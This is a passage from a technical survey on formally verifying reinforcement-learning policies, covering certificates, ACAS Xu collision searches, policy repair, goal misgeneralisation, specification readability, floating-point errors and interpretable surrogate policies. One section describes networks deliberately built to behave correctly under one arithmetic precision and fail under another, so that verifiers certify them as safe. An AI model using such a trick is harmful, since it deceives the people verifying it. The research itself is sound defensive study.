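A single-decision check can also be too strict, as Aurora's two properties about data loss show. The network sometimes fails to lower its sending rate immediately after data loss, but whiRL found no case in which it kept failing to do so for up to eight steps. Which property matters depends on how much harm one late response does.

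whiRL models the Internet loosely. Aurora's input contains its last ten sets of measurements, and after each step the oldest set drops out and a new one comes in. The model allows almost any new measurements, including some that a real connection would never produce. This makes a proof stronger but a counterexample less conclusive. The tested networks also differed from the published ones. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs because their verifier could not handle its original activation functions, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic.

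A search of up to eight steps cannot rule out a failure at the ninth. In 2021, Amir and colleagues extended whiRL with k-induction, which can cover runs of any length. The verifier looks for k consecutive steps without the desired event, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, the event must happen at least once in every k consecutive steps. With k = 5, they proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when network conditions stay poor. The earlier search had timed out on this property.

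They also report a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions, which appears to contradict the two-step loop that Eliyahu and colleagues found. The proof may be about a differently trained network, or about the weaker property that the rate does not stay the same forever.

### Certificates

Sometimes a proof about a single step is enough for a run of any length. In the corridor example, let V(p) = |p|, the robot's distance from the middle, which halves at every step. A function like this, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always decreasing, is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one proves that the system settles at its goal, so there is no need to propagate sets.

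A barrier certificate does the same job for safety. For the car, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed, in whole metres per step. Define

h = d − v(v − 1)/2

The quantity h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 12 metres from the wall, h is 2 at a speed of 5 and −3 at a speed of 6. Braking leaves h unchanged, while holding a steady speed lowers it by v. The car can hit the wall only if h is negative, so a policy is safe from every starting state with h ≥ 0 if none of its actions takes h below zero. To prove this, a verifier has to check one step of the policy and the car together, over all states with h ≥ 0.

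The formula for h came from simple physics. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. This network may satisfy the conditions at every training point but violate them between those points, so it needs verifying too. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that verifying Lyapunov functions built from ReLUs is co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same class of difficulty as proving a step-wise property.

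Their candidate Lyapunov function for a system with two variables was a network with eight ReLUs and 16 regions. It violated the Lyapunov conditions in ten of those regions even though the system does settle at its goal, so the fault was in the candidate. Their tool adds counterexamples like these to the training data, then retrains and checks the network again until it finds no more.

Certificates can also be used while the system is running, to block any action that would violate them. Marzari and colleagues conclude that these methods shift the burden of verification rather than remove it. The verifier doesn't have to analyze long trajectories, but somebody has to find a valid certificate, and failing to find one proves nothing about the policy.

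### The collisions that earlier ACAS Xu checks missed

Each Reluplex proof about ACAS Xu covered a single piece of advice, whereas Bak and Tran studied whole encounters between two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The real system would have to handle much harder conditions, so any failure under these assumptions comes from the system itself.

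They worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as coming within 500 feet at the same altitude. First they rounded the state to a grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees before passing it to the networks. The networks then behave like a finite table, and a program can find each entry by running a network once, without reasoning about its ReLUs.

The program divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million sets. For each set, it computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remained, the collision was impossible. If it reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a path from an ordinary start to a collision.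 Each backward step was exact for the rounded system, so errors did not accumulate.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In a more worrying encounter, the system caused a collision that would not have happened without it. The intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving away from its path, but the networks advised a turn that brought the aircraft back into that path.

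A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle in the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Checking one input at a time can easily miss it, because the problem lies in the change from one input to the next.

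Random simulation also found collisions, but it missed some that the backward search found. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference changed during the encounter, the average fell to 0.07. Across 150 million simulations of this second kind, the fastest aircraft to collide while following the advice flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

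Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after about 32 minutes of computation on 128 processors. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so an operator would have to install the rounding step to benefit from it. It also checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second can pass through the 500-foot zone between checks.

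### Memory, several agents and transformers

ACAS Xu stores only its previous advice, and Aurora only its recent measurements, so an engineer can write down exactly what either memory will contain at the next step. A recurrent network instead carries forward a list of numbers that it computes at each step, called the hidden state. The verifier must track these numbers along with the environment, so a hidden state of 64 numbers turns a problem with two variables into one with 66. It is hard to determine which hidden states are possible, and allowing all of them would include some that no real history could produce. Over-approximation errors then accumulate through the hidden state as well as through the environment.

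A policy is harder to check when several agents act together, because their possible positions multiply. If one robot has 1,000 possible positions, five robots have 10^15 joint positions. A bounded search also needs a copy of every robot's network at every step. Bak and Tran avoided this problem by having the intruder fly straight. If the intruder also followed ACAS Xu, their program would have to consider 25 pairs of advisories at each second instead of five advisories. A proof about one agent also depends on what the others do, so it may no longer hold after somebody retrains one of them.

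Transformers take a sequence as input, which may be a long history of observations. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and use an exponential function to turn scores into weights, so the network is not linear even when it is known which ReLUs are active. Products are also hard to bound tightly. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but treating the two factors as independent gives a range from −1 to 1.

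The tools that Marzari and colleagues list for recurrent networks and transformers all check single decisions. The transformer tool is also the only one on their list that they rate as not ready for use on reinforcement learning policies.

### Using a failed proof to correct the policy

If the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 6 metres per step, changing its next action is too late to stop it hitting the wall. Further training might teach it to slow down earlier, but could also introduce faults elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues' ReachECO method uses a failed closed-loop proof to find where the policy needs to change.

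ReachECO works on controllers that divide the states into a finite grid and assign one action to each cell. It propagates sets of states forwards until one of them may become unsafe, then looks for a different action that avoids the danger. If it finds none, it goes back a step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer, and so on. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then repeats the verification, because the new actions may lead to new states.

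Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns comes with a proof that it is safe for the chosen horizon, or for unlimited time if the reachable set stops growing. If ReachECO cannot find a repair, it reports that.

Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on five controllers for a car that follows another car at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. With the losing set supplied in advance, verification and repair took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's decisions. Retraining the same type of controller on the failures a verifier found also led to a proof, but took 25 seconds and changed about 97% of the decisions. Without the losing set, ReachECO needed about 19 seconds, even when it considered only full braking as a repair.

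In a docking task, it repaired three controllers. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour in tests, it changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

The third task, steering a simulated car, shows how hard it can be to interpret a failed proof. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Some of these cells lay in regions that the test runs almost never visited. The repair may have removed a rare fault, or it may have changed harmless behaviour because the over-approximation was too loose.

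These controllers are logic circuits trained for the purpose rather than ordinary ReLU networks, and all three tasks have few state variables. Kresse and colleagues say the most important challenge for future work is handling systems with more variables.

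## What does a proof leave out?

A verifier proves that a mathematical model satisfies a property somebody wrote down. The model includes a network that calculates with exact numbers and, for a closed-loop proof, a description of the environment. A real vehicle encounters situations that the description omits, and its processor rounds almost every result. The vehicle can therefore behave unsafely even when the proof is correct.

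### Requirements that are hard to write down

The Turtlebot's rule about obstacles was easy to state because its sensors measure distances. "Obstacle directly ahead" means that the front reading is below some number. Temporal logic formulas need a similar translation. They combine basic statements such as "in the conference room", and Manganaris and colleagues explain that a labelling function must determine which of these are true in each state.

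For a robot that uses a camera, nobody knows how to write that function exactly. The input is a grid of brightness values, and a definition of "obstacle" would have to cover every grid that shows a chair, a dog or a glass door, in any light and from any angle. Listing these grids is infeasible, since the number of possible colour images of just 64 by 64 pixels has 29,593 digits.

An engineer can prove a weaker property. One option is to take a photograph of an obstacle and prove that the robot still turns away when every pixel changes slightly, but this proof doesn't cover other photographs. Another is to train a second network to detect obstacles and state the property in terms of its output. That proof doesn't cover obstacles the detector misses, which might include glass doors.

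### A skilled agent that ignores the coin

Sometimes the missing requirement is easy to state, but nobody thinks of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

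This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. The reward was correct, but in the training levels the agent earned the same amount by heading right as by heading for the coin.

It was also unclear what the agent had learned instead. To test whether it was heading for the end wall or simply to the right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. These estimates would therefore have misled anyone who used them to work out where the agent was going.

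A success rate can also hide the fault, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), which promotes its own training method, reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Suppose an engineer proved that the agent reaches the coin in every possible level with the coin at the end. The proof would be correct, but the agent would still run past coins in other places. To catch the fault, the engineer would have to think of moving the coin, and could then also move it during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over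 the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It is less clear whether this is a fault, because the training task never settled whether the colour or the shape mattered.

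### Can people tell what a formula permits?

Somebody has to judge whether a specification is the right one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. The title is a play on signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities and time limits.

The 62 participants judged plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a specification for blue's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The specification appeared as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree.

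On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous kind of error, because a verifier could then prove that a policy meets the specification even though it allows the failure the reader thinks it rules out.

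Only 13 participants knew formal methods. They did somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The task was new to everybody, and mistakes had little consequence for the participants, whereas an engineer who approves a faulty system may face serious consequences. The study therefore doesn't establish how often practising engineers misread specifications, but it does undermine the common assumption that a formal specification is easy to understand because its meaning is exact. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, none of which had tested them on people other than the authors. They propose showing example runs next to the formula, so that a reader can see some of what it permits.

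### When the environment differs from the model

On a dry road, the braking car from the earlier example stops in time if it is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per step. On a wet road, each step of braking might lower its speed by 0.8 metres per step instead of 1. The car then needs 4.2 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 1.8 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 13.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though the proof for the dry road contains no error.

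The engineer can instead prove safety for every braking strength between 0.8 and 1. This covers more cases, but the car must slow down earlier even on dry roads, and a policy that passed before may fail. The range is also a guess. On ice, braking might lower the speed by only 0.3 at each step.

Engineers have less information to work with when a system's surroundings are more complicated. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists the modelling of unpredictable physical environments among the main challenges of verification. One of its cases is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Ocean currents push the vehicle around, its sonar gives limited information, and its developers know only part of its dynamics. They verified the networks that interpret the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop, and they recalculated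 the reachable states during operation to account for uncertainty about the environment.

In another case, developers formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. Some appeared to be met in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed hardware limitations that had not shown up in simulation.

Even an accurate model can become outdated. Brakes wear, and someone may move the furniture or replace a sensor. A monitor can check the proof's assumptions while the system runs. In the car example, it could measure how much each braking step slows the car and raise an alarm if that drops below 0.8. The alarm may come too late for the stop in progress, but the operator will know that the proof no longer applies. The debris-removal project also used runtime monitors, which detected faults that the developers had deliberately injected.

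### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, whole numbers above 16,777,216 are two apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. As a result,

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

but

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

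The order of the additions affects the result, and that order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

Rounding can also break simple properties. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that often replaces sigmoids, which are S-shaped functions that take more computation:

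SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result, but in 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375 while x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute a verifier's claims. They trained networks to classify small images and dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just prove that no slight change would alter the answer. They then searched the permitted changes for one where rounding changed the network's answer. They tried 64 images with each of five ways of running the networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest but least accurate way accounted for 32 of these successes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

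An attacker who can design the network can do far more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like the one above into a network that recognises handwritten digits, and used the results to switch its behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time on the same graphics processor.

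Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. All eight missed a switch that responded to a precision different from the verifier's own. They also missed the hardest of the switches that responded to the order of additions, although that switch never went off in any of the eight computing environments tested. These verifiers may be sound for the exact network and still declare a faulty deployed network safe.

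The danger looks much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined a fast method that bounds how much a network's scores can change for a given change in the input. The method certifies an image if the winning score has a large enough lead. For three ordinary networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual sizes of disturbance. False certificates existed for other images, but only for disturbances of about two millionths or less.

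Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect at the end. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in practice it causes large rounding errors. The altered digit network lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the most affected of the three networks, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

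These experiments used image classifiers, but a similar argument applies to a policy's scores. In the small network checked by hand earlier, the score for "turn" always exceeds the score for "forward" by at least 0.25, while 32-bit rounding errors in such a short calculation are around a ten-millionth, too small to change the decision. An engineer could therefore require a safety margin between the scores, but Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing without a bound on the rounding error.

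Murray's certifier computes such a bound and still takes only milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate the searches had refuted. It covers only certain kinds of network, assumes standard rounding, and certifies fewer inputs than the exact-arithmetic method. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program that implements it.

Another approach is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of them and the wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step. If the rounding error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it.

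### Where an explanation could help

Some developers want a system that people can both verify and examine. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype that supports triage in hospital emergency departments. It applies rules that clinicians specified, and its designers let clinicians inspect its decision process so that they could compare it with their own reasoning. A proof that DAISY follows its rules would not show a doctor whether those rules suit the patient.

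Explanations are most promising when a requirement is missing. Someone who watches a clip of the CoinRun agent running past a coin can see the fault without a formula, and can then write the missing property. But the clip has to show a level where the coin has moved, because in the training levels an agent that heads for the coin looks just like one that heads right.

An explanation can also point to a doubtful assumption about the environment. If it shows that a car's policy brakes at the same distance whatever the road surface, an engineer knows to test the car on a wet road. Somebody still has to measure how slippery the road is, because the explanation cannot reveal that.

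Explanations are poorly suited to finding rounding errors. A picture of what influenced a decision will not show a difference in the seventh decimal place, and if an engineer computes it on a workstation, it describes only the network as it runs there. With one of Szász and colleagues' networks, every explanation could look normal on the workstation while the deployed copy gets almost every answer wrong.

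## Can the network be replaced by a policy that people can read and tools can prove?

An engineer who cannot prove anything useful about a network can train a simpler policy to imitate it, then try to verify that policy instead. This surrogate policy may be a decision tree, a short program or a small state machine. Verifiers handle these much more easily than hundreds of ReLUs, and a person may be able to read them.

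### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree for the Turtlebot might start with "Is the front distance below 0.3 metres?", continue with further yes-or-no questions, and end each branch in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that produces such a tree from a trained network:

1. Run the network several times and record the states it visits.
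2. Label each recorded state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Draw a training set from all the labelled states, picking those where a mistake would be costly more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the tree, add the states it visits to the collection, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

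Step 5 is needed because the tree's mistakes can take the robot to places where the network never goes. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of what to do there.

For step 3, VIPER weights each state by the difference between the best and the worst Q-value:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Suppose that with a wall ahead, turning left has a Q-value of 1.5 and going forward has −1, a difference of 2.5, which is the state's weight. In the middle of an empty room, the Q-values might be 1.50, 1.49 and 1.48, which gives a weight of 0.02. VIPER is 125 times as likely to pick the state near the wall, so more of the tree's limited number of questions cover situations where the choice matters. Because the weights depend on the network's Q-values, VIPER will rarely pick a dangerous state if the network wrongly gives every action there a similar Q-value.

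Bastani and colleagues give an example of why counting mistakes is not enough. The states form a row, and the best policy walks left almost to the end, then steps down to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy in every state except the one where it should step down, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a nearly equal reward at the other end. Fidelity, the share of tested states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the network, would favour the policy that earns nothing.

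The VIPER paper also proves a bound on how much reward this kind of imitation can lose. The bound requires a type of training that nobody knows how to do with decision trees, so it does not cover VIPER. Tests are needed to measure how well a particular tree performs.

### What the trees could do

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward of tree | Reward of network | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
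| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How large a disturbance leaves the action unchanged, at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under approximate physics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three trees achieved the highest possible reward in their tests. The weighting also kept them small. Without it, the Atari Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes to play perfectly, about ten times as many as with it.

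Trees are easy to verify because each branch leads to a box of states in which the action is constant. A program can find how far a state can shift before the action changes just by measuring the distance to the nearest box with a different action. This took less than three seconds per state for the Atari Pong tree. Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and ran out of time on the fifth. It checked a different network trained for the same game, so these times compare two kinds of policy rather than two ways of checking one policy.

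In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the physics is simple enough to write down exactly. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen moving downwards, the tree's paddle returns it within 40 steps. Repeating this argument would cover games of any length, provided the ball's vertical speed never dropped below a minimum. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it.

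They then examined the tree and found a region where it chose a clearly bad action. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses. An engineer could not add a rule to an ordinary network so easily.

The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only ten steps, and all six of König and colleagues' CartPole trees pass the same check. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole policy brings the pole to rest, but neither the tree nor its network brought it to rest, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. They proved this instead for a new tree trained to imitate a conventional controller already known to be stable, so the result does not concern a neural network.

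### Programs and state machines

A surrogate can also be a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for programs that drive a car in a racing simulator. The engineer supplies a sketch, which gives the program's general form but leaves the numbers and conditions open. A search then fills these in so that the program's actions stay close to those of a trained network. Like VIPER, it compares the two on a growing set of situations, adding those that the program gets into. Without these additions, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

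One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. It sets the target engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and to 0.40 otherwise. A standard formula computes the acceleration from the current gap between the engine speed and this target, the gap over the last few readings, and how fast the engine speed is changing. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

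The programs were slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap instead of 54.3 on the easier track and 159 instead of 110 on the harder one. But they finished on all four new tracks, while the network crashed on every one. An engineer who cares about unfamiliar tracks might therefore prefer the programs even without a proof.

Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command cannot jump by more than 0.49. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but describe these as not very useful here because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Neither result shows that the car stays on the road.

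Recurrent networks need a different surrogate because their actions depend on memory. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert them into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite list of memory states, an action for each, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. They train a small network to compress the hidden state into a few units, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the original state from those units. They do the same for the observations and insert both compressors into the policy. Eight such units allow 6,561 combinations, but a policy may use only a few, and a standard procedure merges those that behave alike.

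A machine with three memory states and ten observations was enough to play Pong perfectly. Some of the other machines showed how the network used its memory. In some Atari games it reacted only to the current observation, while in others it played a fixed sequence and made no meaningful use of the screen. This is hard to tell from watching it play.

These machines have two gaps that limit what can be proved from them. Koul and colleagues fill in the transition table from test runs, so it has no entry for any combination of state and observation that never came up. A neural network also still has to decide which of the ten observations the current screen belongs to, and a model checker could explore the whole machine without examining that network.

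### When does a proof about the surrogate cover the network?

A proof that a tree never crashes covers the deployed system if the engineer installs the tree. If the engineer keeps the network instead, perhaps because it is faster, the proof applies only as long as the network chooses the same actions as the tree.

Suppose the tree's fidelity is 99%, a run lasts 200 steps, and disagreements are independent of each other. The probability of a run without any disagreement is

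0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

In these 13% of runs, the network does exactly what the tree would have done, so it cannot crash. The proof doesn't cover the other 87%. Most of them may be safe, since many disagreements are harmless, but the engineer can conclude only that the network crashes in at most 87% of runs. Lowering this limit to 1% would require a fidelity of about 99.995%.

Disagreements between the tree and the network are unlikely to be independent, so the share of runs without any disagreement could be higher or lower than if they were. An average fidelity of 99% could mean that the two disagree at every step of one run in a hundred and never in the others, which leaves 99% of runs free of disagreement. It could also mean that they disagree exactly twice in every 200-step run, which leaves no run free of disagreement.

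The alternative is to prove that the two policies agree. For each branch of the tree, a verifier would have to show that the network chooses that branch's action throughout the corresponding box of states. This is step-wise verification again, with all the computation it requires, and the proof will often fail. The edges of the boxes run parallel to the axes, while a network can switch between actions along a slanted line, so the two policies will usually disagree near the edges. The Atari Pong network cannot be compared with its tree in this way, because its input is an image and the tree's input is a short list of positions and speeds.

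*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) criticises extracted trees for this lack of equivalence. It mattered in simplified Pong, where the ball position that defeated the tree did not defeat the original network, so the imitation had introduced a fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. They proved that the repaired tree never loses, but their evidence for the network was still only 50 perfect games.

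### A network that can be written down exactly

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network before training. They divide the states into rectangular regions and require the action to be a linear formula within each. In one example with two variables and four regions, the action when both variables lie between −2 and 0 is

a = −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂

A neural network computes these coefficients from the boundaries of the region instead of the exact state, so every state in a region gets the same coefficients. After training, an engineer can run the network once per region and write down the whole policy as formulas. A proof about these formulas therefore also covers the network.

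The formulas also make closed-loop verification easier, because the verifier can use them directly and has to over-approximate only the physics. In the most favourable comparison, the tool Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds to verify an ordinary network, while Tian and colleagues verified their policy for the same task in 3.29 seconds, about 438 times faster. Another tool, Polar, took 157 seconds to verify the ordinary network, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 48. Tian and colleagues' method succeeded in all 26 test cases, Polar in 20 and Verisig 2.0 in nine. Twelve of Verisig 2.0's failures were on ReLU networks, which it does not support.

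The hardest task was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The method covered 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other two tools had completed only two steps after two hours. But this task required only one region, so the whole policy for the quadrotor's three controls has just 39 coefficients. It earned about as much reward as an ordinary network. A task that needs many regions would be a harder test, since halving the range of each of the 12 variables already creates 4,096 regions.

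### Checking a graph built from recorded runs

Other researchers keep the original network and verify a simplified model of its behaviour. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states from recorded runs into the nodes of a graph, with arrows showing how often the policy moved from one group to another. The model checker Storm then tests whether the policy reaches its goal with high enough probability without entering an unsafe node. If not, the user sees the offending path in red, with short descriptions such as "near the start" and an estimate of the risk at each node.

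Le and colleagues do not treat a pass as proof of safety, because the recorded runs may lack an important transition. But they treat a violation as certain, which seems too strong because a learned estimate determines which nodes count as unsafe, and the graph can join pieces of different runs into a path that no real run would follow.

Fidelity was low by the standard of the calculation above. The graph preserved the policy's action in about 83% of its nodes for a navigation task, 51% for a maze and 37% for an insulin-dosing task. Grouping the states with a simpler method gave 60%, 36% and 25%. Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task with the better graphs, but only two in total with those from the simpler method.

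After Storm has run, a search program looks for violations in states that seem risky or that the recorded runs hardly cover. It found 94 in the maze and 86 in the navigation task. Le and colleagues then added a shield, which replaces risky actions, in this case with those of a backup policy. Storm then found no violations, but the search still found 63 and 57, respectively. Some of the violations found by the search may not be real accidents, because it counts one whenever the learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold. It also alters some states along the way, possibly into ones the system would never reach.

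They also give a theorem that limits the probability of missing a violation. It assumes that the graph covers or flags every unsafe run, that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere, and that the program recognises unfamiliar states. The first assumption is doubtful because they themselves warn that the graph can omit critical transitions. They also take for granted that the search finds any violation in an unfamiliar region, although it had a budget of only 100 runs in the experiments.

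### Explaining a shield

A shield can also be built with a model checker instead of a learned estimate. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) start from a finite model of the environment and a safety property. For every state and action, they calculate the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. If every action is too risky, it allows only the least risky one.

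The network can choose any action the shield permits, so nobody has to prove that it agrees with a surrogate. The same shield would also work if the network were retrained. Like any closed-loop proof, the shield depends on the model of the environment.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk can accumulate over repeated actions. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of ending in a hole and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and a completely safe action is also available. With the threshold of 7.5% that Rieder and colleagues use in one task, the shield permits the risky action every time. An agent that tries it up to 20 times has a 64% chance of falling into the hole. A threshold of zero, which they use for driving on a highway and taxiing an aircraft, prevents this.

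A shield is normally a huge table of permitted actions, so Rieder and colleagues explain it with three kinds of tree. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver wants to know why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that only braking is allowed below 5 metres. The third follows the consequences of the blocked action. The car would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision.

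The tree that classifies situations is exact, so it never misdescribes the shield. The trees are also much smaller than the table, as the highway tasks show:

| Highway task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for everything | Nodes in the tree for situations | Average nodes in a tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
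| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation helps most when the car can change speed, because a single tree is already small when the speed is fixed. The trees can also use quantities that an engineer defines by hand, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

The driver learns why the shield blocked an action, but not why the network selected it or why the network selects one permitted action over another. If the network repeatedly selects acceleration towards obstacles, these explanations will describe the danger correctly each time but won't show what is wrong with the network.

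### Is a tree with hundreds of nodes readable?

The Atari Pong tree has 384 questions and 385 possible endings. If it were perfectly balanced, a person could trace any one decision by answering about nine questions. Predicting the policy's general behavior would mean keeping hundreds of such paths in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes VIPER's trees as explainable, because one can always list the rules behind an action, but deep ones as not interpretable, because people cannot carry out the computation themselves.

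The claim that people can read these policies rests on argument rather than on tests with readers. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a solver could verify and did not test them on readers. Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and offer their programs as examples. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. Fewer nodes probably help, but a small tree that tests unfamiliar quantities may be harder to understand than a larger one that tests distances and speeds.

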